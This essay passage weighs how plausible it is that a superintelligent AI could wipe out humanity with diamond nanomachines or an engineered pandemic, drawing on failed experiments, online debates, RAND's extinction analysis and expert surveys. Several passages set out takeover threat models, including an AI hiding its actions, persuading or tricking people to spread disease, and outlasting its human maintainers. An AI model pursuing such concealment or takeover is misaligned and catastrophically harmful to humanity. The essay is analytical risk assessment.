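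Almost everyone on the project worked on theory, and Moriarty's team was the only one doing experiments. In 2004 he had publicly argued that even the simplest of the proposed reactions was "practically near-impossible", and the correspondence that followed led him to join. His group started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few poor images of the surface. Atom-by-atom work requires a microscope with an extremely fine tip. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether they had placed any atoms. They then turned to silicon, where they made a tiny mechanical switch.

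The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without anyone placing carbon on diamond. In 2023, 33 years after IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in single atoms, Moriarty said nobody had yet used such microscopes to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Earlier forecasts were wrong. In 1995 Drexler suggested 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed it would arrive by 2010. The computational physicist estimated that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever arrived.

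One small team's failure over ten months is weak evidence about whether the machines are possible, but better evidence about how well people can design them on paper. After the theorists had published about a dozen papers, the experimenters couldn't get a clear view of the surface.

Research on softer molecular machines has progressed much further. In 2016, three chemists won a Nobel Prize for molecules that work as lifts, muscles and axles. A British team has built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere when the acidity changes. Other researchers have used a robot made of DNA against tumours in mice. David Baker shared the 2024 chemistry prize for designing new proteins by computer. These successes make protein machines more credible but add little to the case for diamond ones.

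### Would a superintelligence need the laboratory?

Advocates of the nanomachine story reply that the failures of human scientists are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem mostly requires reasoning, and that testing would not take very long.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that building nanobots would require experiments no matter how intelligent the designer was. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already measured exactly how its components behave. Nobody has measured the components of a new kind of nanomachine. Physicists know the relevant laws well enough, but they can't practically use them to calculate how a large, complicated collection of atoms will behave.

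A commenter who had defended the nanomachine route in 2008 replied that this style of thinking would have ruled out AlphaFold 2. Sceptics had told him then that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to work out how proteins fold, and he had claimed only that it could design special proteins that folded predictably. AlphaFold 2, which is far short of superintelligence, later learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins.

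AlphaFold 2 is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what computers can't calculate, but it learned from a database of protein shapes that laboratories had built up through decades of experiments. There is no such database for diamond machines, so an AI would have to create one or manage without it. Another commenter worried that errors would accumulate, so that a long chain of predictions could fail even if each one was fairly accurate.

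Others thought that an AI could manage with far fewer experiments. It could carefully simulate a few basic parts and then treat them as standard components, as engineers do with transistors. It could test its methods against the large amount of chemical data already on the internet. It could also leave generous safety margins, as bridge builders did long before anyone could calculate the stresses. But those builders could learn from bridges that fell down, and engineers still find out how strong a steel is by pulling a sample until it breaks or by looking up the results of earlier tests.

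The computational physicist thought that experiments would be the main bottleneck for an AI trying to build nanomachines in secret. If it hired people to do the laboratory work, it would have to work at human speed. If it wanted an automated laboratory, people would have to build it first, which would probably take more than a few years. A commenter who argued with him imagined a million cooperating superintelligences in control of an obedient country. He expected them to build the laboratory within a few years at most, and perhaps in less than one. He also doubted that they would be limited to human speed, because people would only be doing the physical work.

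Their estimates show where they really disagreed.

| Claim | Advocate | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose, self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is possible in principle | about 80% | 0–10% |
| A self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible in some material | 95% | above 95% |
| A million superintelligences could build one within a few years | about 50% | no figure, but he guessed not |
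| Someone will build one out of diamond-like material | about 5% | no figure |

Both men were nearly certain that something better than bacteria could exist, though the advocate used a stricter standard, a machine dramatically more impressive and easier to program than living things. They disagreed mainly about how quickly anyone could build it. Even the advocate gave only about a 5% chance to the diamond version that critics ridicule.

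The advocate said that he had more or less made up his 50%, and he thought the physicist had made up his numbers too. But since nobody knows how much more research the problem needs, he suggested assuming that ten times as much as humanity has done so far has a 5% chance of being enough. If it isn't, another tenfold increase has another 5% chance, and so on. After *n* of these steps, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

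By this rule, superintelligences that did 10,000 times as much research as people have done would have about a 19% chance of success. To reach 50%, they would need roughly 30 trillion times as much. The 5% was only an illustration, and at 15% per step they would need about 20,000 times as much for a 50% chance. Still, the advocate's own example gives a much lower chance than he guessed unless the AIs do an enormous amount of research.

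He also argued that the physicist's reasoning would have led someone in 1600 to declare flying machines impossible, or thousands of years away. The physicist answered that someone in 1600 who said they were at least a century away would have been right. They eventually agreed that the problem was extremely hard and that people would not solve it soon. Advocates can accept everything the diamond experiments showed and still believe the story, because in the story people don't do the research.

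### What AI adds to biology

An AI trying to cause a pandemic could use tools and methods that laboratories already have. The leading AI developers treat this as a practical danger. They test whether new models can help with biological weapons and have set thresholds at which they add safeguards.

Early tests found little effect. A study by RAND, an American policy research organisation, found that the language models then available "did not measurably change" the risk of a biological attack. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began to assess whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. In February 2026, a randomised trial found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage.

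AI may still help. A trial can miss a modest effect, models have improved since mid-2025, and someone with training may get more out of them than a beginner. The trial is also a poor guide to the pandemic story, in which the AI is far more capable than any scientist and doesn't need to teach a novice.

Governments and their advisers are preparing for more capable systems. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises about how a government might respond to a "viral uplift" scenario, and discusses better biological surveillance and early warning. In August 2026 RAND published nine strategies for reducing the risk, which is potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to the summary in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

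Institutions prepare for pandemics partly in response to evidence, but this would make sense even if the AI threat were small, because disease surveillance also catches natural outbreaks. Preparing for nanomachines would bring no such benefit. The greater effort that institutions put into pandemics is therefore weaker evidence about the relative likelihood of the two dangers than it seems.

The argument about experiments applies to diseases too. Biologists can't reliably predict how a new pathogen would behave in billions of people, so an AI trying to make one far worse than anything in nature would also face uncertainty that it couldn't remove by thinking. Someone who uses this argument against nanomachines should accept it here. The two mechanisms differ in their starting points, because natural pathogens already copy themselves and spread between people, while the designers of a diamond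 machine would have to achieve the equivalent from nothing.

### Leaving no survivors

In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction, and he knows of no credible work that describes how it could happen. He cites estimates that the 1918 flu killed 1 to 5% of the world's population, and that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas.

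In 2025 a team at RAND published an analysis of whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", and tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate as possible means, and set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

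People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them, in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 alive, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994%.

The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people. But people who escape one disease are more likely to escape the others, since someone on a remote island might avoid them all for the same reason. The team considered this isolation the main obstacle, because communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find some way to reach them.

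An AI would also have to keep running. Vermeer lists four things it would need: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the full report notes that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. Yudkowsky prefers nanomachines as an example for much the same reason.

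Vermeer writes that the team judged pandemics "a plausible extinction threat". The full report, as quoted by The Sociable, is more cautious and concludes that the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. The team was more certain about a less familiar method, the mass production of powerful greenhouse gases. It called this "a true extinction threat", although it was unclear how an AI would help bring it about. People who warn about AI rarely use this example, so the method that comes to mind most easily isn't always the one that looks most lethal on examination.

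In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND's team had no reason to assume an AI would limit itself to three methods. It also thinks RAND asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could kill the remaining people at any time and by any means. Such an AI would not need advanced robots to spread a disease if it could hire people to do it or trick them into it.

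A commenter replied that this moves the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately asked only whether particular methods could kill everyone. Both points are fair. A pandemic that left millions alive would not be an extinction, but it might leave the survivors unable to resist, as the disease does in the story about Sable. Something else could then kill them.

RAND did not analyse nanomachines. Vermeer mentions them only as something people with the most extreme views expect, and his team chose the three methods it did analyse because people commonly regard them as threats to human existence. Experts can therefore decide whether to examine an idea based on its reputation.

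In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two ways nanomachines could kill people. In the first, the machines drift through the air until nearly everyone has inhaled one, then all release a poison at the same moment. They say only that "almost every human" would die, and mention a submarine crew as a possible exception. Like a pandemic, this method could miss isolated people, though fewer of them, because nobody would have any warning.

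In the second mechanism, the machines multiply until they use up everything people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas's calculation that such machines could black out the sky in less than three days. They regard this as a middle estimate and suggest the true limit might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

By arithmetic alone, a machine the size of an alga that copied itself every hour would need about 100 doublings, or four days, for its copies to outweigh all life on Earth. Algae that doubled every 15 hours would get there in about two months, but in more than a billion years they never have, because they run short of light and nutrients and other organisms eat them. A new kind of machine might have no predators, but it would still need light and raw materials. Nobody can test how far it would spread, so the claim that nanomachines would kill everyone rests mainly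 on descriptions by the people who imagined them.

### What experts have estimated

At a conference in Oxford in July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom asked researchers who study global catastrophes for their best guesses about various disasters before 2100 (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
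|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic (the worst one) | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology accident (the worst one) | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic (the worst one) | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

These experts thought nanotechnology weapons were more than twice as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. Advocates report the opposite view among their audiences. But the experts thought the two were equally likely to kill a billion people, and that the pandemic was slightly more likely to kill a million. Ordinary listeners may agree with the experts about which is more likely to kill a million people, and never consider whether anyone would survive.

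Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they probably worried about them more than most experts do. The question about nanotechnology weapons covered all such weapons, while the question about engineered pandemics covered only the single worst pandemic.

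Later estimates for engineered pandemics vary widely. In 2020, Ord put the risk at about one in 30, counting disasters that people survive but never recover from as well as extinction, and claimed only to give the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts this with Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who in 2017 called the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", and notes that the philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's figure too high. There is little data to decide between them.

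Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, twice the 2008 median, but gave no separate figure for nanotechnology. In a more recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The question did not specify how AI would do this.

### Evidence or fashion?

Since 2008, nanotechnology has almost disappeared from these discussions. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review devotes several paragraphs to disease and one sentence to atomically precise manufacturing, which he gives as an example of a technology nobody has developed yet.

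New evidence explains part of the change. The experiments on diamond began in the year of the survey and came to nothing, and the dates that Drexler and Yudkowsky suggested passed without any nanofactories. Over the same period, biologists made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and computers became very good at predicting protein structures and designing proteins. Someone who followed this would reasonably have become less worried about nanomachines this century and more worried about engineered diseases.

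But the main scientific objections to nanomachines were already public in 2008. Smalley had made his case in 2003, the National Research Council had given its verdict in 2006, and nobody has since shown that the machines are impossible. The experts at Oxford may also have taken nanotechnology more seriously because *Prey* and the argument over grey goo were recent. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that availability bias might have affected the answers.

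Some of the worry about nanotechnology weapons may now be counted as worry about AI. In 2008, people could count an attack with nanotechnology weapons separately from an attack by an AI. If they now expect an AI to invent the weapons, they may count the same event under AI. This could explain the rise in estimates for AI, but so could the rapid progress of AI, and we can't separate the two explanations using the surveys.

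The new evidence is mostly about what human scientists can build. It is a good reason to expect no nanofactories from them for decades, but a much weaker reason to think that a superintelligence would fail. The advocate who debated the physicist seems to have drawn this distinction, since he no longer expected human scientists to succeed but still gave superintelligences an even chance. People who stopped discussing nanomachines altogether may have concluded more than the evidence supports.

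| Question | Nanomachines | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Is it physically possible? | Yes for soft machines that resemble living cells. Unproven for strong, general-purpose machines that copy themselves. | Yes. Pathogens exist, and laboratories have modified them. |
| Could an AI bring it about soon? | Nobody is close to building the machines. Whether a superintelligence could do so within a few years depends mainly on how many experiments it would need. | Much closer, because the basic tools exist. Models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help, but a far more capable AI might not need human experts. |
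| Would it kill everyone? | Probably, if the machines worked as described, but nobody can test the description. | Doubtful for disease alone, because isolated people could survive. RAND could not rule it out. |
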